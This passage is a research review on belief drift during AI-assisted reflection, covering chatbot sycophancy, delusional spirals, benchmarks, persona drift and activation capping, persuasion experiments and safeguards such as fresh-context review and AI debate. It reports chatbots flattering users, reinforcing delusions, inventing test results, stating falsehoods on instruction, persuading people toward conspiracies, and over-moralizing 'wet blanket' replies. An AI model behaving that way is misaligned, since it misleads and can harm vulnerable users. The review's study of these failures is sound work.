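One way to define good reflection is to pick a procedure that seems best for everybody, such as giving the person all the facts. But facts alone may not tell people what to want, and two copies of the same person who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different values. Another way is to use whatever procedure the person already trusts. But people are often torn about which procedure to trust, and their trust could be misplaced. The last is to use the procedure that the person's wiser self would approve. This is circular, because a cult could brainwash someone into believing that brainwashing is the path to wisdom, and that person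 would then approve of having been brainwashed.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Neither judgment is neutral, because each depends on the values she holds when she makes it.

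He still thinks some values can be ruled out. Almost every version of himself he can imagine becoming would reject torturing cats, for example, however much they disagreed about other things. He suggests treating these imagined selves as advisers. He would trust one that had merely seen more of the world, but would trust advisers less the harder they were to understand. He thinks people partly create their values by choosing them, rather than only discovering them.

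Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety and philosophy for many years, thinks that morality is largely a competition for status and that most people have little interest in working out their values by careful reasoning. In an interview with Forethought, a research organization, he discussed how status games distort moral decisions. If he is right, reflection may start from values that people adopted to impress their group. Someone whose friends admire harshness towards outsiders could make that value more consistent, apply it to more cases, and arrive at a frightening morality without making a logical mistake.

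Good arguments can also lead people to views far from the ones they started with. Some philosophers argue that evolution gave us our moral feelings because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that we therefore have little reason to think those feelings track any moral truth. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments support drastic changes to human values, and they propose using them to test AI systems. They are a hard test for people too, because someone who gives up compassion after reading one may have followed the reasoning or may only have become confused.

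Rejecting every conclusion that seems strange would avoid this, but another Forethought interview raises the concern that if people select against "weird" results when AIs reason about morality, they could lock in something mediocre. The concern has some historical support. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should stop punishing sex between men, which then carried the death penalty. He never published it. Anyone who judged his values by how many people shared them would have said he had drifted.

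Bentham's essay also shows that arguments about values often contain claims people can check. His opponents said that sex between men weakened the men and threatened the population, and he replied partly with evidence from ancient Greece and Rome.

### If two careful people disagree

Suppose two friends start with similar values and think about them for a year. Both get their facts right, listen to objections and end up with consistent views. Anna concludes that she should give most of her income to strangers, and Ben concludes that he should spend his on his family. Has either of them drifted?

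Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, so they would say that at least one of Anna and Ben is mistaken if their conclusions really conflict. But a mistake isn't always drift. Ben may have believed what his best arguments supported, just as a detective can follow the evidence carefully to the wrong suspect. Some realists expect careful thinkers to agree eventually, so they would take a lasting disagreement as a sign that something went wrong, but they still wouldn't know whether to suspect Anna or Ben.

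An anti-realist who thinks that values depend on the person can say that each is right by their own standards. On this view, their disagreement isn't evidence of drift. But Ben could still have drifted. He might falsely believe that charities waste all their money. Or he might have changed his mind because a chatbot praised his devotion to his family every evening, an influence he wouldn't accept as a reason if he noticed it.

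The anti-realist then has to say which Ben's judgment counts. The earlier Ben might object to the praise, while the later one thinks it helped him see clearly. This is the same problem as with the novel, and it has no generally accepted solution.

Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. If Anna and Ben had reached the same conclusion, it might have been because the conclusion was true or because they had used the same chatbot.

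Realists and anti-realists about values both count a change of values as drift when it rests on a false factual belief held with growing confidence, and both can object to a contradiction. They disagree about changes that involve neither problem. "Belief drift" may be the wrong term for those changes, because the two sides don't agree that there is any evidence to drift away from.

### Signs of drift, and how they mislead

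When no decisive test exists, people can still look for signs of drift in how a belief changed, though these signs are much weaker evidence than the result of a proof checker. Suppose a sign appears in 80 percent of cases of drift and 30 percent of genuine discoveries. If drift and discovery were equally likely beforehand, seeing the sign would make drift 73 percent likely. But if only 1 in 1,000 theories of some kind is sound, the absence of the sign would raise a theory's chances only to about 1 in 290. So the signs are more useful for deciding when to slow down than for confirming a surprising theory.

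**Objections don't lower the person's confidence.** Suppose someone claims he can trisect any angle with a compass and straightedge. If his proof gets longer after every objection but his confidence stays the same, he is probably defending the conclusion rather than testing it. The same is true of someone who answers each counterexample to a moral principle by adding an exception for it.

But good theories also survive objections, sometimes with a patch. In the nineteenth century, Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he had predicted. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet he proposed didn't exist, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. The two patches were equally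 reasonable when he proposed them. Astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet, but the trisectors' longer proofs offered no new test of this kind.

Giving way easily isn't a reliable sign of sound reasoning either. Felix Ehrenhaft held a correct belief about electric charge and then gave it up. A person can also concede dozens of details without ever letting anyone question the main claim.

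**Confidence rises without new evidence.** Someone who was 60 percent sure of a theory in March and is 95 percent sure in June should be able to name what changed. If nothing changed except that they kept thinking about it, the mere-thought effect is a likely explanation. People remember their earlier confidence poorly, so this check works best if they wrote it down at the time.

But thinking can justify more confidence even without new observations. A mathematician who closes a gap in a proof has good reason to be surer of the result than before, and can point to the step that was missing. Someone who has merely grown used to an idea usually can't point to such a step.

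The sign can also fail to appear when it should. ChatGPT's invented test results looked to Brooks like a steady supply of new evidence, so he could have answered anyone who asked what had changed. Asking how many of his reasons came from outside the chatbot would have revealed more.

**One sign of drift is that the answer depends on the order of the questions.** If someone weighs evidence fairly, the order in which they meet it shouldn't affect their conclusion. Suppose Clara is undecided about a claim, then learns one fact that multiplies the odds in its favor by 4 and another that divides them by 4. She should finish undecided, whichever fact came first.

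Now suppose she takes evidence against her current leaning only half as seriously, so that a factor of 4 counts as 2 (its square root). If she meets the favorable fact first, her odds rise to 4 to 1 and then fall only to 2 to 1, leaving her 67 percent sure. In the reverse order, she ends up 33 percent sure. The facts are the same, so the difference comes entirely from myside bias. A conversation with a chatbot can have the same effect, because early answers shape later ones.

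But order can also matter for reasons other than drift. A student who reads a physics paper before learning calculus will get less from it than one who learns calculus first. Carlsmith suspects that people's values may still depend partly on order however well they reflect, just as the friends someone happens to meet at 20 can shape what they care about at 50. Nor does getting the same answer in every order show that someone has discovered something, since a bigot may do so because none of the questions affects what he thinks.

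## What can developers change in the AI itself?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more flattering. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Since an update can make a model more sycophantic, developers can presumably also use updates to reduce sycophancy. They have good reason to try, because neither truthful replies nor warnings were enough to prevent spirals in simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

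### Training against agreement

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one attempt. Its researchers collected about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, and had a Claude model judge whether the replies were sycophantic. The model judged them sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was also higher when users pushed back against Claude (18 percent) than when they didn't (9 percent).

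The researchers identified common ways users push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, the model wrote two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies fit the company's written principles for Claude's behavior. The resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

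Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused this, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude also did the grading both during training and afterwards, so it could have missed the same kinds of flattery both times. Anthropic chose to focus on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Conversations about spirituality may matter more for belief drift, since a private cosmology is more likely to come up there than in a conversation about a quarrel with a partner.

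Training against sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralize too much. A model that objects to every idea is as useless a critic as one that praises every idea, because neither one's replies depend on how good the idea is.

New models also don't always improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent models. It more often obeyed instructions to state falsehoods when it judged them fairly harmless.

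Developers also have to decide which beliefs the training should cover. OpenAI tells its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. That would cover someone who thinks the television is sending them messages, but it might not cover a retired engineer who has a mistaken theory of gravity and isn't distressed.

### Recovering from a bad start

Most tests check whether a model responds badly in a new conversation. But someone in a delusional spiral may already have received hundreds of flattering replies, so the model has to stop flattering them partway through the conversation.

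In December 2025, Anthropic tested newer models by having them continue real conversations between people and older Claude models. Changing course partway through a conversation is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* likewise found that chatbots' own earlier messages did the most to keep delusions going.

Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10 percent of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. But in simulated conversations that started from scratch, all three scored 70 to 85 percent lower than an earlier model, Opus 4.1, on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A developer who ran only the simulations would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The correction rates are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't specifically select conversations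 in which the older model had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction.

But models can break with their earlier replies. When the old conversations involved mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. Scores for sycophancy were much worse, which Anthropic attributes to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users. It then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

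The later results for Opus 4.7 came from a similar test that used only conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic, so they are some evidence that newer models recover better, at least in conversations about relationships.

If a model doesn't recover, asking again may not help. Suppose a chatbot had an independent 10 percent chance of correcting itself each time a user asked for a reality check. Its chance of failing 50 times in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. ChatGPT failed all of Allan Brooks's 50-odd reality checks, so either its chance of correcting itself was far below 10 percent, or each answer depended heavily on the ones before.

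### When the model itself drifts

A model's stated opinions, like its user's, can change during a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to fulfill. Each model then discussed each question for ten rounds with another model that took the opposite side, and answered it again.

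GPT-5 changed its position 54.7 percent of the time after a debate, and 72.7 percent of the time when the other model used information to persuade it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9 and 27.2 percent. Reading without discussion usually had a smaller effect, though Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied an opinion, and these choices shifted too. Stated opinions mostly changed in the first few rounds, whereas the models' actions changed more as the conversation went on.

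Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a model that never changed its position would be a poor partner for reflection. But they make a model's agreement less informative. Suppose a chatbot ends up agreeing after a long argument 80 percent of the time when the user is right and 50 percent of the time when the user is wrong. A user who started out 50 percent sure should be only about 62 percent sure after the chatbot agrees. If the chatbot agrees equally often in both cases, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

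Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) looked for signs of change inside the model. (This Lu is not the one who studied guesses about foreign students.) They had three models play 275 characters, including a consultant and a ghost, and recorded the activations, the internal numbers that produced each reply. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant.

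In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their usual character while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Users tended to cause this when they shared something painful or pressed the model to describe its own experience. An AI reflection partner would probably have many conversations like these.

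Lu and colleagues' remedy, "activation capping", sets a minimum position along the axis. Let *h* be the model's activations at one layer, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1), *p* the position of *h* along the axis, and *τ* the minimum. The software then replaces *h* with:

*h* − *v* × min(*p* − *τ*, 0)

If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 7, the last term is zero and nothing changes. If the model is at 2, the term is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and moves the model back to 5.

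Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that try to trick a model into playing a dangerous character by nearly 60 percent, without lowering the model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and other abilities. The evidence on delusions is much weaker, because it comes from one staged conversation about AI consciousness. Without capping, the model told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model was more cautious and didn't reinforce the delusion. The researchers tested only open models that were less capable than the leading ones.

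Capping holds a model to its usual character, so it can't remove a fault that is part of that character. Flattery may be one such fault, since ChatGPT began praising Brooks's ideas while helping him with an ordinary question about pi.

### How researchers test for spirals

Single-prompt tests are the easiest to run, but they can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3 percent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of simulated conversations with several turns (margin of error 14 percentage points). Part of this gap arises because a longer conversation has more chances for a bad reply. If each reply independently had a 99.3 percent chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 87 percent chance of containing no bad ones. The rest of the gap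 could come from harder scenarios or from the model's judgment getting worse as the conversation continued. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

The model scored 94 percent on the same test when it had the system prompt from Anthropic's own website, a set of instructions it receives before every conversation. This safeguard is easy to add and appears to work. But other companies that build products on the model have to write their own instructions, and their users may get less protection.

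OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports progress on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. Like those in Anthropic's test, these conversations are about self-harm or violence, so good scores don't show that a model would handle a mistaken theory well.

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench tests for delusional spirals more directly. The model Kimi K2 plays a user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the tested chatbot for behaviors such as pushing back, escalating and reinforcing delusions. The 30 opening prompts cover mania and conspiracies, but also theory development and intellectual exploration, which are closer to what a healthy person might want from an AI reflection partner.

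Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether such results hold for the ChatGPT that people use. Researchers normally test models through an API, a connection that lets software send messages automatically. The team ran 14 of the Spiral-Bench prompts through the API on GPT-4o and GPT-5, and also had research assistants copy the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand.

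GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

Averages can also hide when in a conversation a chatbot does something. On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most often at the fourth turn and then less and less. GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation continued, when a user in a spiral would need it most.

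Kirgis and colleagues then compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with those from Spiral-Bench in August. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI launched an updated version on 3 October, which may explain the change. Someone who chooses a chatbot because of its test scores may therefore use a different model from the one that was tested.

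Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. One told GPT-5 that they were in an ambulance and then at the hospital, apparently chatting the whole time.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations. They point out that earlier tests, including Spiral-Bench and *The Psychogenic Machine*, relied on simulated ones. They took 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 of the 19 people in the earlier chat-log study. The tested model replied to each of the person's messages, and another model judged each reply. The test then moved on to the person's next real message, regardless of the tested model's reply.

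The table shows how often the tested models' replies contained delusional behaviors, such as endorsing a user's delusion.

| Model | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without extra reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better the second time. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had selected passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so even the same model would tend to look better on a second try. The fairest estimate of OpenAI's progress is therefore the drop from about 50 to 16 percent, not from 86 to 16. Companies have since released newer models, but these results show how widely models can differ on the same conversations.

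A model that rarely shows delusional behaviors can still be a poor partner. Qwen3.5-9B rarely did, but when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them in only 5 percent of replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. More capable models weren't always better. Behaviors such as expressing romantic feelings for the user appeared in 13.6 percent of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 percent from the larger and newer Opus 4.7. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference.

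Longer conversations made several problems worse. Each extra 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about four percentage points. With 350 extra messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. The main scores come from short stretches of conversation, so they may underestimate the risk in an exchange as long as Brooks's. Moore and colleagues also didn't test memory that carries over from one conversation to the next.

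### How should a model disagree?

All of these tests measure what the model writes, not whether the user ends up with a more accurate belief. A reply could get the top score for pushing back without convincing the user.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In follow-up experiments, the conversations still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert, but not when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts.

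This fits what happened when Dudley sent angle trisectors a printout of the errors in their own constructions. Both approaches gave people specific evidence about their beliefs instead of telling them that experts disagreed with them.

But a 20 percent drop leaves most people believing the theory to some degree, and conspiracy theories differ from delusions. Most conspiracy theories make public claims that other people have already investigated, so a model can draw on a lot of evidence. But if a man thinks his neighbor is sending him signals, no journalist has checked that claim. Delusions also resist conflicting evidence by definition, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites 2016 clinical work that found contradicting them is often ineffective.

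A model can avoid flatly contradicting a delusion without agreeing with it. It could tell the man that the signals sound frightening and ask what he has noticed, while making clear that it sees no evidence that they come from the neighbor. Anthropic thinks that acknowledging beliefs without reinforcing them partly explains why Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Nobody has shown that this approach weakens a delusion, but it may keep the person talking to a model that doesn't endorse it.

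When a user objects, the model should change its answer only if there is a new reason to, not because the user repeats the objection more forcefully. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 maintained that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but acknowledged that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

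### Could a model that corrects people also mislead them?

A model that is good at talking people out of false beliefs might be just as good at talking them into false ones. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*). A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. But telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

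That result suggests that accuracy gives the truth an advantage, but only a partial one, because one-sided facts also changed people's attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Developers could lose this advantage by training models to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

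Whether persuasiveness helps depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the user. Suppose it is right in 80 percent of disagreements about yes-or-no questions, and users adopt its view half the time, whether or not it is right. Users then go from being right in 20 percent of these cases to being right in 50 percent. If the model is right in only 30 percent, users who adopt its view equally often fall from 70 percent to 50. A model may do well on familiar conspiracy theories and much worse on an original idea, where a mistaken objection could discourage someone who is right.

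Anthropic has tried to measure the danger of deliberate manipulation by testing a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on a simulated influence campaign. The model scored high enough to reach the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The people the model tried to influence were simulated, and the test may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

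Developers often can't tell which answer to a question of value is accurate, so they can't use accuracy to decide which way a model should steer a user. The model's own position may also be unstable, as GPT-5's was in the discussions of moral dilemmas and safety.

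## How should AI-assisted reflection be set up?

How well AI-assisted reflection works depends a lot on its setup, as well as on the model. Users can decide who reviews an idea, what the reviewer knows about it, what to write down beforehand and whom to consult. Monks who lived alone worked out rules for such decisions about 1,600 years ago.

### The monk in the well

John Cassian lived among the hermits of the Egyptian desert in the late fourth century. In *Conference 2*, he tells the story of Hero, an old man who had spent 50 years there. Hero fasted harder and kept to himself more than the others, and wouldn't join them even for the Easter feast. He came to believe that an angel was visiting him and that his virtues had put him beyond danger. One night he threw himself down a deep well to prove it. The other monks pulled him out nearly dead, and he died on the third day, still sure that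 the angel was real.

The story is poor evidence that solitude deceived Hero, because years of fasting could have caused the visions and Cassian tells it to teach a lesson. Cassian follows it with a more useful rule, that a monk should tell an elder everything he thinks as well as what he does. Abbot Moses, the main speaker, holds that a wrong thought weakens as soon as the monk reveals it.

But Moses also wants monks to accept the elders' decisions on every point and never do anything new. A monk who obeyed might be safe from private revelations, but he would never discover anything the elders didn't already know. Nor could the elders correct a mistake they shared, such as their belief that a devil had really visited Hero.

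The rule can also fail if the elder is cruel, because critics can't correct people who are afraid to approach them. Moses describes a young monk who confessed his sexual desires to an old man, who told him he was unworthy to be a monk. The young monk was leaving the monastery for good when another elder, Apollos, stopped him and admitted to having the same desires. Cassian's companion Germanus says monks hid their thoughts because they had heard of an elder who scolded people for them.

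Psychotherapists have a gentler version of the rule, called supervision. A therapist regularly discusses cases with a colleague, who may notice that the therapist is getting drawn into a patient's view of the world. But the supervisor often has only the therapist's account to go on, whereas peer reviewers read the scientist's paper. Journals also often keep reviewers' names secret so that they can object without fear.

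### A reviewer who hasn't heard the story

Fresh-context review is a form of peer review in which a model assesses an idea without seeing the conversation that produced it. It addresses the problem that a chatbot is more likely to agree if it has agreed earlier in the conversation.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether a model could recover from a user's pressure without a fresh start. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Across 14 combinations of seven open models and two question sets, either attempt restored the model's normal behavior in only two or three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored it in 11.

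Deleting the history returned answers to normal in all 14 cases, but this is true almost by definition, since "normal" meant how the model answered without that history. Deleting only some of the insistent messages helped, but didn't bring the models fully back to normal. Giving models reliable evidence while keeping the history raised their accuracy from 37 to 93 percent. However, that evidence came from the test's own materials, and someone with a new theory has no comparable evidence to provide.

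A new conversation may not give a fresh review if the chatbot has stored information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree more when they had any information about the user. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reports that the researchers used two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Short memory profiles, which summarize stored information about a user, raised agreement more than anything else in three of the five models. One model showed no significant change. A user who wants a fresh review should switch memory off first.

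It is less clear that a fresh reviewer finds more mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Criticisms that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
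| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines both columns, the fresh reviewer clearly beat a second review in the same session, but did not clearly beat a first review. Song originally reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, then narrowed the claim after discarding a run with unreliable records. Even the fresh reviewer missed nearly three quarters of the errors, so a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that an idea is sound.

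A user can also misuse fresh reviews by asking again until one is favorable. If each review had an independent 20 percent chance of approving a bad theory, ten reviews would produce at least one approval 89 percent of the time. To avoid this, users can decide in advance how many reviews to get and count all of them.

### Presenting the idea as someone else's

Hiding who had the idea is meant to reduce a model's deference to its user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added an unsupported claim to factual questions that four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic could answer correctly, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the wrong claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. A user who writes "a professor told me this"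 may therefore get a worse review than one who says the idea is their own.

The way a user words an opinion also affects how accurately a model answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion on 14 open models. The worst was to write "we think" and ask what "we" think the answer is. When the opinion was wrong, this wording cut accuracy to 28 percent, 29 points lower than with no opinion. Attributing the opinion to an expert cut accuracy by 16 points, and attributing it to another AI had a smaller effect. Someone who has spent weeks building a theory with a chatbot may well call it "our theory", which is close to the worst wording in the experiment.

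Phrasing the idea as a question may also help. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions.

Pretending to dislike the idea is riskier, because a sycophantic model may agree with the dislike. A user could instead present the idea in two new conversations, once as something a friend believes and once as something a friend rejects. If the model's verdict changes with the friend's opinion, it is weak evidence about the idea.

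These experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody has shown that disguising a moral theory slows anyone's drift. Shapira and colleagues also found that models that resisted the user's claims tended to resist better-supported claims too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a credible source, and was right in half of the questions, they adopted it 27 and 98 percent of the time. A critic that rarely defers to the user may therefore also be hard to persuade with good evidence.

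### A separate advocate and critic

Having one model argue for an idea and another argue against it should counter myside bias and one-sided evidence. The user doesn't have to come up with the opposing case, unlike someone who tries to "consider the opposite" alone. A colleague who plays devil's advocate may argue the opposing case only weakly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue for views they didn't hold.

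Researchers have tested this arrangement on people more directly than they have tested the other AI measures. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They either questioned two AI debaters on opposite sides or talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with the debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent with the adviser.

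*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser made no clear difference. But the gain was smaller for a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed, and could easily have been due to chance.

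The adviser is a weak comparison in both experiments because it argues for the wrong side half the time. It will therefore do about as much harm as good, whereas ordinary chatbots are right more often. The results are also less encouraging for stubborn beliefs, which matter most for drift. Among the people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment who were wrong and very confident, 33 percent corrected themselves after a debate and 42 percent after talking to the adviser. That difference could be chance, but it is not evidence that debate works better on people who are already sure.

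*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models preferred to defend the position the judge already held, and that the second speaker had an advantage. So the user should assign the sides without revealing a preference and have both models write at the same time. The Scholarly Kitchen adds that the two should work in separate conversations so the critic doesn't adopt the advocate's assumptions.

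### Is a second model a second opinion?

Using a critic from another company doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

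*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

These figures imply that when one of the three is wrong, another used as its critic will also be wrong about 60 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 8 percent.

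A weaker but less similar model might catch more mistakes than a second leading model would. The small open models in the study were right only about two thirds of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By the same arithmetic, a small model would catch about 55 percent of a leading model's mistakes, compared with 40 percent for another leading model. The small model would also reject about a third of the leading model's correct answers, so the user would have to sort good objections from bad ones.

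Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent models. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest that choosing models by how differently they write is better than choosing them by company. They used file compression to measure these differences among 38 models. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

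All of these studies had answer keys, but a moral theory usually has none, so models could share a bias about values without anyone being able to count it as an error. A second model is useful for finding objections, but its agreement should raise the user's confidence only a little. Agreement among the monks' elders had the same weakness, because they all believed in visiting devils.

### Writing things down and stopping for a while

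If people write down beforehand what would change their minds, it's harder for them to rescue a theory by adjusting it after every objection. Clinical trial registration does something similar, but for private beliefs the practice is only a proposal. It's also hard to apply to values, where the test may have to be an implication the person would refuse to accept, such as a duty to abandon a sick parent.

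People also don't notice gradual changes in their beliefs, which a dated record of what they believe and how confident they are can show. Someone whose confidence rises by three points a week will go from 50 to 95 percent in 15 weeks without a noticeable jump. If each entry also gives the reason for any change and the source of that reason, the person can see how much came from the chatbot. Keeping this record seems likely to help, but nobody has tested whether it slows drift, and people can still write down bad reasons.

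Pauses are meant to interrupt the mere-thought effect and the loss of sleep that can come with excitement. The experiments on distraction and delayed second guesses give some support for pauses, but none involved a theory someone cared about. A pause also has no effect on the chatbot. Song points out that models don't rest between sessions, so if the user returns to the same conversation after a month, the chatbot will have the same history.

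### People who are free to disagree

Regular contact with other people is the oldest of these safeguards and directly addresses epistemic isolation. People also differ from models in their information and goals, so they are less likely to share a model's mistakes.

The cases of Allan Brooks and Bob Berenz show that being among people isn't enough. A useful critic understands the subject or the person's life and loses nothing by objecting, so an employee or a fellow believer may not qualify. It's best to arrange the meetings before the reflection starts, because people who become convinced of something may avoid those who doubt it, as Brooks did with his brother.

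The evidence that this prevents drift is indirect, because no experiment has randomly assigned chatbot users to see a skeptical friend every week. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even a little honest outside evidence would slow a spiral considerably. Carro and colleagues found that groups who read a debate and then took a weighted vote improved from 46 to 65 percent accuracy, though these were strangers answering one question.

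Chatbots may also weaken this safeguard. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel, and the other person in the quarrel is often the one most willing to disagree with them.

### Six weeks with a moral theory

Suppose Ruth is a hospital administrator whose sister tells her that she constantly helps people as a way of controlling them. Ruth starts to wonder whether it is always wrong to help someone who hasn't asked. The table shows her reflection over six weeks, with her confidence in brackets.

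| Week | With an agreeable chatbot alone | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
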